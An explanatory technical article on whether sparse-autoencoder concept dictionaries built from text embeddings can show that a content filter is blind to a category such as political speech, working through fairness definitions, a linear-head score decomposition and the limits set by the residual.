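# Can concept dictionaries built from embeddings certify that a classifier is blind to a category?

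## Embeddings, filters and concept dictionaries

A content filter is a program that decides which texts or images a service will withhold. Often, a large neural network first turns each input into an embedding, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and a much smaller classifier makes the decision from that list alone. This saves computation, because one embedding can serve a search engine and several filters. It also makes the filter's decisions hard to interpret, because no single number in the list has a meaning a person could look up.

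A concept dictionary helps people interpret an embedding by breaking it into a few parts from a large stock, each with a name such as "sports statistics" or "music reviews". Researchers built these dictionaries to find out what a model represents. An auditor may also want to use them as evidence that a filter does *not* respond to some category of input. Whether a dictionary can supply that evidence depends on the exact claim and on what the dictionary leaves out.

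The operator of a messaging platform might say that its filter for violent threats does not respond to political speech. The filter should flag "I know where you live and I'm coming tonight" but not "Vote the whole council out in May". Some messages are harder to classify, such as "We will bury them at the polls", or a threat to shoot a senator, which is both political and a threat. "Respond" is also loose, because it can stand for several claims, and in practice some can be true while others are false.

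### How the filter reads an embedding

We write x for the embedding of a message, which is a list of numbers. The list has 1,024 numbers for the open model E5-large and 1,536 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. We can think of x as a point in a space with that many dimensions, where texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together.

The part of the filter that goes from x to a score is the head. The simplest kind is a linear head, which multiplies each coordinate of x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

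s = w·x + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b from messages that people have labelled as threats or as harmless. The filter then usually converts the score s to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and flags the message if p exceeds a threshold. Because p always rises with s, a threshold on p is equivalent to a threshold on s. For example, a threshold of 0.9 on p is a threshold of about 2.2 on s.

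For example, suppose embeddings have two coordinates, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A message with embedding (1.5, 0.2) scores 3.0 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.8, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.86, and the message passes. The head's score depends only on how far x lies along the direction w, so changing x at right angles to w has no effect.

A dense embedding represents each concept with many coordinates that are also used for other concepts. The weight vector w therefore has no single entry for "politics" that an auditor could check is zero. To examine w in terms of concepts, the auditor needs a different set of axes.

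### Taking the embedding apart

The usual way to find such axes comes from research on the inside of language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a 512-neuron part of a tiny one-layer model. They found that single neurons were poor units of description. One neuron, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of neuron outputs. The directions overlap, but this does limited harm because any one input contains only a few of the concepts.

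If that is right, it should be possible to write the vector x as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock:

x ≈ b_dec + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Here each dᵢ is a direction, aᵢ is the amount of it in this particular input, and b_dec is a fixed offset. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to do this. Its encoder computes the amounts,

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Its decoder adds the directions up again to give a reconstruction x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ. Training adjusts all the weights to keep the following quantity small, on average over many inputs:

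‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The squared distance keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The sum penalizes activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each dictionary entry i is a latent with activation aᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ. The residual, x − x̂, is the part of the original that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

The penalty on activation is necessary because the dictionary has more latents than x has coordinates, so an unconstrained autoencoder could simply copy the vector through. But the penalty also shrinks activations that ought to stay large. Many newer SAEs therefore drop it and keep only the k largest activations for each input, setting the rest to zero. The designer chooses k in advance.

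This objective has no term for names, categories or filters. Bricken and colleagues count that as an advantage, since they can later use a latent's effect on the model's output as an independent check. For an auditor it is also a drawback, because training favors latents that reduce reconstruction error on the training corpus. A distinction that is rare in that corpus, or that moves the vector only slightly, may get no latent, even if some filter weights it heavily.

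### From activations to whole texts

The vectors that Bricken and colleagues decomposed each belong to one token, a word or piece of a word, whereas a filter's input is an embedding of an entire text. Sparse, readable sentence embeddings go back to at least 2018, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026). The modern form of the idea starts with *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* by O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024). They used text-embedding-3-small to embed about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts, and trained separate SAEs on the two collections. Their main dictionaries ranged from 3,072 latents with 16 active per abstract to 9,216 latents with 64 active.

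Many of the latents were related. O'Neill and colleagues counted how often pairs of latents were active on the same abstract and linked the pairs that co-occurred most, with each link running from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. The links formed what they call feature families, each with a broad parent latent and several narrower children that often appear with the parent but seldom with each other. Depending on the dictionary, between 23% and 41% of the latents belonged to a family that met their standard for interpretability. An auditor looking for "politics" in a dictionary should therefore expect a cluster of latents at various levels of generality, and has to decide which ones to include.

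The reconstruction is good but incomplete. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a dictionary of 12,288 latents on E5 embeddings of about 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. With 32 latents active per sentence, it accounted for 92.6% of the variance in the embeddings. The other 7.4% is in the residual, which a filter also receives as part of x.

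O'Neill and colleagues also warn that their subject areas were narrow and that a dictionary for general text would have to be considerably larger. This warning applies to the example platform, where messages can be about almost anything.

### How a latent gets its name

Training produces numbered latents without names. Because there are thousands of them, a language model normally labels each one by looking at the inputs that activate it and guessing what they have in common. O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five abstracts on which a latent was most active, plus random abstracts on which it was inactive, and asked for a label. A cheaper model then received only the label and had to predict whether the latent would be active on each of six abstracts, three activating and three non-activating. The median correlation between its confidence and the truth was 0.85 to 0.98 for the astronomy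 dictionaries and 0.65 to 0.71 for the machine learning ones.

Those figures are respectable, but the test was light. It used only six abstracts per latent, and random negatives are easy to tell apart from the activating texts. Suppose a latent in a general dictionary is labeled "politics" but covers only elections. The label will still pass, because the activating texts are all political and the random ones are mostly about something else. An auditor who trusted the label would then overlook texts about taxes, strikes and immigration.

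Naming a latent after its strongest examples can also mislead, because its weaker activations may cover other things. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows a latent whose highest activations all concern nuclear weapons, while its lower activations cover international conflict in general. Another latent is most active on the Space Shuttle, but is also weakly active on the ordinary verb "shuttled". *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes published online, argues that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet is active. Some latents have no single meaning to name. One in Shin and Kim's dictionary is active for Ajax the football club, the warship and the Greek hero.

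Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a label as weak when it consists only of selected activating examples. They ask for tests with near misses and counterexamples before treating a label as well supported.

### What researchers do with dictionaries

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the approach into a toolkit for analysing large collections of text. Despite the title, their SAE decomposes a "reader" model's (Llama 3.3 70B) activations at each token, not a dense text embedding. For each of the SAE's 65,536 latents, the toolkit keeps the highest value reached anywhere in the document. This gives each document a vector in which nearly every entry has a readable description. Jiang and colleagues use these vectors to compare datasets, find unexpected correlations, cluster documents and search them. In a sample of 5,000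 internet comments, for instance, latents for offensive language tended to occur with latents for race, gender and religion.

On the example platform, the toolkit could show whether political messages often contain violent language. That would be useful to know about the messages, but it wouldn't show how the filter classifies them, because the filter's head takes a different vector as input.

Other researchers have applied dictionaries to classifiers themselves. Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool they tried on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. They trained an SAE with 6,144 latents, 8 of them active at a time, on the classifier's 768-dimensional internal activations. For each latent, SAEfarer collects the articles that activate it and tabulates their predicted topics against the true ones. For example, a user can find the latents that most often accompany science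 articles misclassified as business. Five doctoral students who tried the tool mostly liked it, though some doubted the quality of the latents. Kerrigan and colleagues note that their rankings show correlation and do not establish that a concept causes a prediction.

In *Towards Explaining Classification Models in Security with Sparse Autoencoders*, Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers for hate speech and deepfakes, which are closer to the threat filter. They obtained meaningful concept explanations for both tasks, but also found problems that they think researchers must solve before the method is useful in security work.

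Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, rebuilt a classifier instead of only explaining it. They trained SAEs on the activations of a neural detector of AI-written text and discarded every latent whose description did not predict its activations well enough. They tested the descriptions on documents from the whole range of activation strengths, which partly answers the objection to naming latents by their top examples. They then used a simple logistic regression on the remaining latents to classify texts. On held-out texts from the same source as the training data, the rebuilt detector reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 96.8, compared with 98.0 for the original.

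### Why "it does not respond" is harder to show

All of these studies look for things that a classifier responds to. The operator of the threat filter claims that it does not respond to a particular category, and several people might want evidence for that claim. A compliance officer may need it to answer a complaint that the filter silences one side of an election campaign. A regulator might want it before the election, and a company might want it before licensing the filter. Users whose messages the filter removes have the most direct interest in the evidence, but they usually have the least access to the filter.

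One good case is enough to show that the filter responds to political speech. Suppose an auditor finds a latent that is active on campaign messages and ablates it, setting its activation to zero while leaving the rest of the embedding, including the residual, unchanged. With a linear head, the score changes by exactly −aᵢ(w·dᵢ). If that change is large, the auditor has found a real effect that others can reproduce. They may still disagree about how to describe it, because the latent may track angry slogans more than politics as such.

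No single example can prove that a classifier is blind to politics, because that claim covers every political message, including those not yet written, and every way politics could affect the score. Bricken and colleagues list what a good decomposition would let researchers do. The list includes showing that a network uses some property of the data on a specific example, but not showing that a network never uses a property.

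An auditor who finds no political latent with any effect on the score would still have to rule out that the dictionary missed the concept, as dictionaries sometimes do. Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, trained SAEs on about 1.1 million embeddings of speech from customer-service calls. Most of the speech was in English, but none of the dictionaries seemed to have a latent for English, although there was one for Spanish and the embeddings distinguished the two languages. Pluth and colleagues suggest that the SAEs encode English as the default and use a latent only for departures from it. On a platform where most of the talk is political, a dictionary could lack a latent for politics for the same reason.

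A larger dictionary does not by itself guarantee a latent for every concept the model knows. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in a dictionary of 34 million latents. A latent can also stay inactive when its concept is present, because the concept may split across several latents or a more specific latent may absorb it. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from an inactive latent that the information is absent.

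A dictionary's labels can be incomplete. In the dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used, 4,015 of the 65,536 latents had no description available. They think this may be because Goodfire, the company that made the dictionary, had removed many of the latents for harmful content. An auditor of a filter for violent threats would want to see those latents among the first.

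## What it means for a filter to be blind to a category

The sentence "our threat filter does not respond to political speech" can express at least five different claims, and evidence for one may not support another. To distinguish them, let C be 1 for a political message and 0 for any other. Let D be 1 if the filter flags the message and 0 if the filter lets it pass. Let U be everything else about the message, such as whether it contains a threat and what language it is in. Let P be the probability distribution over messages that people actually send on the platform.

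### Five claims

The simplest claim is silence, which means that the filter flags no political message at all:

D(m) = 0 for every message m with C(m) = 1

A campaign manager who hears the operator's sentence will probably understand it this way. Under silence, the filter can treat other messages in any way.

Parity means that the filter flags political and non-political messages at the same rate:

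P(D = 1 | C = 1) = P(D = 1 | C = 0)

Fairness researchers call this demographic parity, and their C is usually a person's sex or race. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) notes that for a yes-or-no decision, demographic parity is equivalent to statistical independence. Here, that means knowing whether a message is political doesn't help predict whether the filter flagged it.

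Parity can conflict with accuracy. Suppose 2 in 1,000 political messages contain a real threat, but only 1 in 1,000 other messages do. A perfect threat filter then violates parity. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, cite a bound for such cases. Under parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their rates of real threats, which here is 1 in 1,000. The filter could reach parity by missing half of the political threats.

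Conditional independence compares only messages that are alike in other respects:

P(D = 1 | C = 1, U = u) = P(D = 1 | C = 0, U = u) for every u

*The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) gives the example of university admissions, where one may want decisions to be independent of gender among applicants to the same department without requiring that independence across the whole university. For the filter, the natural comparison is between political and non-political messages that contain the same kind of threat.

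No auditor can record everything else about a message, so in practice U is a short list of properties, and whether the filter counts as blind depends on which properties are listed. If U contains only the length of the message, a perfect threat filter fails, because political messages of a given length contain more threats than other messages of that length. If U contains candidates' names and the word "election", the filter passes almost automatically, because C adds little to what U already reveals. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) gives a similar example from image classification. A classifier's output for "dog" may depend on the concept "stick" across all images but be independent of it once we know about "tail" and "paws".

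Counterfactual invariance is about changing a message. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define it as the requirement that a prediction stay the same when one property of the input changes and all else stays fixed. In the notation used here:

D(m₁) = D(m₀) for every pair m₁, m₀ that differ only in C

One of their examples is a sentiment classifier, whose output should not change when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". For the threat filter, an auditor might change "senator's" to "dentist's" in "I'm coming to the senator's house tonight".

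Absence of information is a claim about the embedding x, whatever head the operator puts on top of it:

I(x; C) = 0

I is the mutual information between x and C, which measures how much knowing x reduces uncertainty about C. It is zero only when x and C are independent. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) starts from this condition and then studies a weaker one, in which only a chosen family of classifiers, such as linear ones, must fail to predict C.

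The filter computes D from x alone, so D cannot contain information about C that x lacks. If x contains no information about C, parity therefore holds for every possible head, as Parikh and colleagues also show. But a general-purpose embedding almost certainly does contain information about C, because a search engine that uses the same vectors has to be able to find political news.

### How the claims come apart

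A filter that flags every real threat and nothing else isn't silent, because it flags the threat to shoot a senator. It is conditionally independent of politics if U records whether a message contains a real threat. It is also counterfactually invariant, because changing the target from a senator to a dentist leaves the threat in place. It fails parity if threats are more common in political messages than in others.

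If the filter also has an exemption for politics, it passes anything political and flags all other threats. This filter is silent on political speech because it detects political speech. It fails parity, conditional independence and counterfactual invariance, since replacing the senator with a dentist turns a message that passes into one that the filter flags. With a linear head, the exemption could be a large negative weight along a political direction. An auditor who ablated a "politics" latent would then find a large effect on the score, which would refute invariance of the score and show how the filter stays silent.

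A filter that never flags anything satisfies the first four claims. It never flags anyone's politics, its flag rates are equal because they are all zero, and no edit changes its decision. This leaves open whether x reveals the category.

Parity can also hold when every decision depends on the category. This example adapts an abstract one from Fawkes and Evans (2023), *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. Suppose half of all messages are in capitals, whatever their topic or content, and a filter flags political messages in capitals and non-political messages in lower case. It flags 50% of each group, so parity holds. But changing any message's topic while keeping its capitalization flips the decision. The average effect of this change, which Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) use to measure a concept's influence in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, is also zero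 because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Conditional independence holds if U records only threats, but fails if U also records capitalization.

Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of statistical independences, however large, bounds how often a yes-or-no output would stay the same under the change. In the other direction, Veitch and colleagues show that counterfactual invariance implies parity under some causal structures, and equal flag rates among inputs with the same true label under others. Failing a test of the right independence can therefore refute invariance, but passing it gives little support for invariance.

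Training can also make a classifier less sensitive to a change of category while widening the gap in its predictions between groups. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, then tested them on pairs of photographs in which an image editor had changed the person's apparent sex. With ordinary training, the prediction changed in 10.26% of pairs. A method that penalized different predictions within a pair reduced this to 2.53%, but the largest difference in prediction rates between men and women with the same true hair color rose from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points. Jung and colleagues attribute such failures to properties like hair length, which correlate with sex in the photographs but stay the same when the editor changes the person's apparent sex. A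 threat filter could behave similarly if it reacted to swearing and people swore more when writing about politics.

Removing information about group membership can widen the gap in error rates between groups. Parikh and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that makes the internal representation nearly independent of group membership. On a benchmark called Dutch, the gap between the groups in positive predictions fell from 0.30 to 0.01, but the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31. This is expected in theory when the true label is positive more often in one group than the other, because a classifier that predicts positives equally often in both groups must then make more mistakes of some kind in one of them.

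### Score and decision

Each claim about D has a counterpart about the score s, and the counterpart is usually stricter. Suppose the threshold is 2.2 and political content adds 0.6 to the score. A message that would score 0.9 without political content scores 1.5 with it, and passes either way. One that would otherwise score 1.9 scores 2.5, and the filter flags it. Only messages that would otherwise score between 1.6 and 2.2 get a different decision. If an auditor's test set has no messages in that band, the filter will look invariant.

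The difference matters when the operator changes the threshold, perhaps to catch more threats after an attack. At a threshold of 1.2, the sensitive band moves to scores between 0.6 and 1.2, where there may be many more ordinary messages. The political effect that was already in the score then changes decisions.

Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) make the same point about parity in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*. Enforcing it at one threshold does not guarantee it at others. They propose "strong demographic parity", which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group. They measure violations by averaging the gap in positive rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and this average is zero only if the distributions are the same. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) also distinguishes a strong form for the score from a weak form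 for the decision. The strong form implies the weak one, but the weak form does not imply the strong one.

Checking that w is at right angles to a "politics" direction does not show that a filter with a linear head is blind to politics. Teneggi and Sulam prove that, in three or more dimensions, a right angle neither implies statistical independence nor follows from it. Their proof uses vectors of length 1, which many embedding models produce. If such a vector has a large component along the political direction, its component along a perpendicular w must be small. Strongly political messages would then rarely reach an extreme score, and the filter would flag fewer of them, although w has no political component.

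An operator should therefore say whether a claim is about the filter's score or its decisions and, if it is about decisions, which thresholds it covers. A claim about decisions may be enough for a user who only cares whether a message gets through, but it isn't enough for a company that plans to license the filter and choose its own threshold.

### How far "never" reaches

The strongest reading of "the filter never flags political speech" covers every possible political message, including messages in any language, misspelled messages, and strings built to fool the filter. A single flagged message would refute it, even one that nobody would send in earnest.

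A weaker claim covers only messages from a stated distribution, such as everything users will send in March. The operator can allow a small rate of exceptions, such as one flag in 100,000 political messages. Even the formal definition of Veitch and colleagues is a claim of this kind, since it requires equality "almost everywhere", which permits exceptions that have zero probability.

A claim about a distribution can become false even if the filter doesn't change. Suppose that before an election 1 in 1,000 messages contains a threat, among political messages and others alike, and the filter flags exactly those, so parity holds. If the campaign raises the rate among political messages to 3 in 1,000, parity fails, although the filter treats any given message as it did before. Parikh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for absence of information. A representation that is independent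 of group in one population may not be independent of it in another where the groups' true rates differ. Independence among inputs with the same label still holds after that kind of shift, as long as the distribution of inputs within each label and group stays the same.

The weakest claim of blindness covers only messages that resemble a labelled sample. Auditors often can't support a stronger claim, but they still need to define "resemble", because a sample of English posts about a national election may be a poor guide to how the filter treats Welsh posts about a parish council.

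Every version depends on which messages count as political. The operator could write a definition, such as "speech about government, elections or public policy", but readers will disagree about whether a nurse's complaint about her pay qualifies. A list of parties and candidates removes that disagreement because a program can apply it, but it misses "Vote the whole council out in May", which names nobody on the list. If a panel of annotators votes instead, the claim covers whatever most of the panel regards as political. If the guidelines tell annotators that a threat is never political speech, the filter that flags only real threats is silent on politics by definition.

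Counterfactual invariance also requires deciding what it means to change *only* the category. Jung and colleagues had five annotators check 720 edited pairs of celebrity photographs against guidelines, and 230 pairs passed. The guidelines listed nine sex-related facial features, plus makeup, which isn't a sex characteristic but which the image editor tended to remove.

For text, there may be no pair of examples that differ only in the category. Taking the politics out of "We will bury them at the polls" might give "We will bury them in the woods", which a threat filter should treat differently. Goyal and colleagues warn that changing one concept while holding the others fixed may be impossible, for instance when concepts exclude each other. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) addressed a related problem by training language models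 on about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference matters for a correct answer, and trained for consistent answers only where it doesn't. An auditor of the threat filter would need similar labels, and the audit's result would also depend on them.

Exact invariance may also be too strict a requirement. Fawkes and Evans show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is exactly invariant only if it uses nothing that the category affects. If the category affects every input in such a model, only constant functions qualify, such as a filter that never fires. The theorem does not cover continuous embeddings, but a change of topic probably shifts most coordinates of x a little. A claim with a tolerance, such as "the decision changes in at most 1 in 10,000 pairs", is more likely to be true.

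### What refutes and what supports each claim

A filter is silent on political messages only if it never flags one, which no finite list of passes can prove, although a single flagged message would disprove it. Testing every possible message is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows about 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. A filter that flags one political message in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of flagging none in a random sample of 1,000 political messages.

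A single pair of messages can also disprove counterfactual invariance. Parity and conditional independence concern rates, so one flagged campaign slogan is not enough to disprove either. An auditor needs enough messages to show that a difference in rates is not due to chance.

Proving a universal negative doesn't always require testing messages. If every embedding has length 1, the earlier head with w = (2, −1) and b = −1 can produce a score of at most √5 − 1, or about 1.24, so a filter with a threshold of 2.2 can never flag anything. This proof is easy because it covers all embeddings of that length. A proof about political messages alone also has to establish where their embeddings can lie, which can't be determined from the head's formula.

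| Claim | What would refute it | What kind of evidence could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | One political message that the filter flags | A proof that the score stays below the threshold wherever political messages can lie; for a stated distribution, a large random sample with no flags supports a low rate |
| Parity | A difference in flag rates too large to be chance | Similar flag rates in large random samples of political and other messages |
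| Conditional independence | A difference in flag rates among messages with the same recorded properties U | Similar flag rates within each such group, with U fixed in advance |
| Counterfactual invariance | One valid pair, differing only in the category, that gets two different decisions | A proof that the head uses nothing the category affects; many varied pairs give weaker support |
| Absence of information | Any classifier that predicts the category from new embeddings better than chance | A proof based on how the system produces the embeddings; the failure of many kinds of classifier gives weaker support |

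## The argument from the dictionary, premise by premise

An auditor with a concept dictionary might argue that because the dictionary has latents for politics and none of them changes the threat filter's score, the filter does not respond to political speech. The argument is attractive because it seems to cover every political message at once. It has four premises, and the algebra of a linear head shows what each one contributes.

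### Splitting the score

With the residual written as r, the dictionary's account of an embedding is exact:

x = b_dec + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + r

Substituting this into s = w·x + b gives

s = Σᵢ aᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b_dec + w·r + b

Each latent adds its activation times w·dᵢ to the score. The factor w·dᵢ, the offset and the constant b are the same for every message, so two messages' scores can differ only through their activations and residuals.

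Suppose that "Vote the whole council out in May" activates two latents:

| Part of the score | Activation | w·dᵢ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Elections" latent | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Urging people to act" latent | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Residual, w·r | | | −0.2 |
| Offset, w·b_dec | | | 0.3 |
| Constant, b | | | −1.0 |
| Score | | | −0.3 |

The message easily passes at a threshold of 2.2. The "elections" latent can't contribute to this message or any other, because its w·dᵢ is zero.

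The equation holds for any dictionary, even a thousand random directions with made-up names, because the residual contains whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The equation is therefore no evidence that the names are right or that the auditor has found all the political latents.

Running w through the encoder as if it were an embedding is a shortcut that can mislead. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes a similar problem with directly decomposing steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. An encoder is trained on embeddings and returns only non-negative amounts, but a head can have a negative weight along a concept. If the filter had an exemption for politics, the encoder might return zero for the political latents even though w·dᵢ would be clearly negative.

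### Four premises and what they prove

The premises are:

1. **Same input.** The filter reads the embedding that the dictionary describes.
2. **Coverage.** The latents labelled as political are active whenever a message is political.
3. **No effect.** Those latents do not move the score.
4. **Nothing elsewhere.** The other latents and the residual carry nothing of the category.

Take two messages, m₁ and m₀, that differ only in that m₁ is political. Subtracting one score from the other removes the fixed terms and leaves

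s(m₁) − s(m₀) = Σ_political Δaᵢ(w·dᵢ) + Σ_other Δaᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·Δr

where Δ is the change from m₀ to m₁. If the political latents have no effect, the first sum is zero. If there is nothing political elsewhere, the other activations and the residual stay the same, so the remaining terms are zero too. The two messages get the same score, and hence the same decision at every threshold. This is counterfactual invariance, or insensitivity to the category.

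The four premises don't imply that the filter is silent on politics. Even if all four are true, the filter flags a threat to shoot a senator, because the threat activates latents for violence. Silence doesn't require the premises either, since the filter with an exemption for politics is silent but violates the third.

It doesn't follow either that the embedding contains no information about the category. If the political latents are active on political messages and inactive on others, anyone can read the category from the embedding. Parity would follow if "carry nothing" meant that the other activations and the residual, taken together, were statistically independent of the category. But they aren't independent if political messages contain more threats than other messages, because the latents for threats will then be active more often on political messages.

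The derivation does not use coverage, but the auditor needs it as evidence that there is no political content outside the political latents. If a political message leaves every political latent inactive, then whatever the embedding contains about its politics must be in the other latents or the residual. Splitting and absorption cause this often enough that a separate section covers it. Even perfect coverage would not be sufficient, because a political latent can be active while some of the political content is outside the political latents.

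### Whether the dictionary describes the filter's input

The operator may have fine-tuned the embedding model on its own messages after someone else built the dictionary. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared language models' activations before and after fine-tuning. The two sets had very high cosine similarity, but an SAE trained on the original model gave significantly different latents for them. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues) proposes that the original features remain relevant after fine-tuning but that the model repurposes them. If so, a latent's old label may no longer describe the messages that activate it.

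High cosine similarity also puts only a weak limit on how much two scores can differ. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99 are about 0.14 apart, so if w has length 2, their scores can differ by up to about 0.28. The auditor should therefore put the same messages through both systems and check that the vectors match coordinate by coordinate.

Even with the right model, the messages may be unlike those the dictionary was trained on. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which uses SAEs to steer an image model, measures this mismatch by the fraction of variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained, and skips steering when the fraction is high. A value above 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is worse than using the average vector every time. An auditor could similarly exclude messages with a high fraction from the claim, but on a messaging platform these might be the ones with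 slang and misspellings, which a filter is most likely to misclassify.

### Whether the political latents have no effect

This is the easiest premise to check for a linear head, because the auditor only has to compute w·dᵢ for each political latent, and the result holds for every message. But these products will rarely be exactly zero, and small ones add up. Suppose w·dᵢ is 0.02 for each of 40 political latents, and a message activates ten of them at a strength of 3. Those ten add 0.6 to the score, which is enough to push a borderline message over the threshold. The auditor therefore needs to limit the sum as well as each latent's contribution.

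*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a test called Targeted Probe Perturbation. Researchers train a probe (a simple classifier that reads one property from a vector) for each of several classes. They then ablate up to 50 of the latents most relevant to one class and measure the accuracy of every probe. If the latents are well separated, only the probe for that class should get worse.

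An auditor could adapt this to the threat filter by ablating all the political latents and watching both the threat score and a probe for politics. A stable threat score supports the premise that those latents don't affect it. The probe should no longer detect politics. If it still does, political information remains in the other latents or the residual. Some of the probe's success may come from topics that often accompany politics, such as complaints about taxes, so the auditor would need to check for this before concluding that the audit has failed.

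### Whether anything political lies elsewhere

If the political latents have exactly no effect, their terms drop out and the score equals the contributions of the other latents and the residual, plus a constant. Asking whether those contributions change with politics is then the same as asking whether the score does, which was the auditor's original question. The dictionary helps only if the auditor can show independently that the other latents and the residual contain nothing political.

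A theorem about how well concepts account for a model's output seems to offer help with the residual. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE

Every error here is a root mean square, which is the square root of the squared error averaged over a chosen distribution of inputs.

- RE, the reconstruction error, is the root-mean-square length of the residual.
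- FE, the fidelity error, compares the score of the original embedding with the score that the same head gives to the reconstruction.
- MCE, the model completeness error, is the smallest error that any function, however complicated, could achieve when predicting the score from the activations alone.
- L is the head's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the score can change per unit of distance in embedding space.

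The first inequality holds because one way to predict the score from the activations is to rebuild the embedding and apply the head to it. The best way can't be worse than that. For a linear head, the second inequality takes two lines. The scores of the embedding and its reconstruction differ by

s(x) − s(x̂) = w·(x − x̂) = w·r

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖‖r‖. Squaring both sides, averaging over inputs and taking the square root gives FE ≤ ‖w‖ × RE, so L is simply the length of w.

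This bound is conservative. In tests on an image classifier with a linear final layer, Kůr and colleagues found a fidelity error of about a quarter of the bound, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect that layer's output. An auditor with access to a linear final layer doesn't need the bound, since w·r is easy to compute for each message.

A bound on the average error can't show that large errors never occur. Suppose ‖w‖ = 2 and RE = 0.1, so the fidelity error is at most 0.2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the score is then off by 1 or more on at most 0.2²/1², or 4%, of messages. The share reaches 4% if the residual has length 0.5 and points along w on 4% of messages, and is zero on the rest. RE is then exactly 0.1, and the score is off by 1 on that 4%. On a platform with a million messages a day, that is 40,000 messages.

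The problem is worse for rare categories. If 1% of messages are political and all the error falls on them, the score of each political message can be off by 2 while the fidelity error is still 0.2. A political message whose reconstruction scores 0.9 could then have an actual score of 2.9, and the filter would flag it. The auditor can guard against this by measuring the error on political messages separately, but the result is still an average over the political messages in the sample. A limit that holds for every embedding in a region requires other methods.

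The theorem also does not cover the other latents. Suppose a dictionary rebuilds every embedding perfectly and has a latent labelled "local news" that is active on council business, with w·dᵢ = 0.5. All three errors are zero, yet the filter still responds to council politics. Kůr and colleagues note that their guarantees do not establish what the concepts mean.

### What researchers find in the residual

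Studies usually report how much of the variance a dictionary explains, which makes the residual look smaller than it is. Shin and Kim's dictionary left 7.4% of the variance of sentence embeddings unexplained. Because variance is a squared quantity, the length of the typical residual is √0.074, or about 27%, of the typical distance between an embedding and the average one. Other dictionaries do much better. *FoGConcept* (2026) reports an SAE for a model that detects freezing of gait from motion sensors. The SAE explained 99.76% of the variance and preserved nearly all the information the model needed for its task, but the length of its typical residual is still about 5% of the typical distance from the average.

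An auditor could perhaps ignore the residual if it were random noise. To test this, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a linear function that predicts the residual from the original activation, using about 247,000 activations from each of several language models. The function explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE, which suggests to them that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Part of this predictability could come from SAEs reconstructing everything slightly too small, which would leave a faint copy of the activation in the residual. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the linear prediction had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation.

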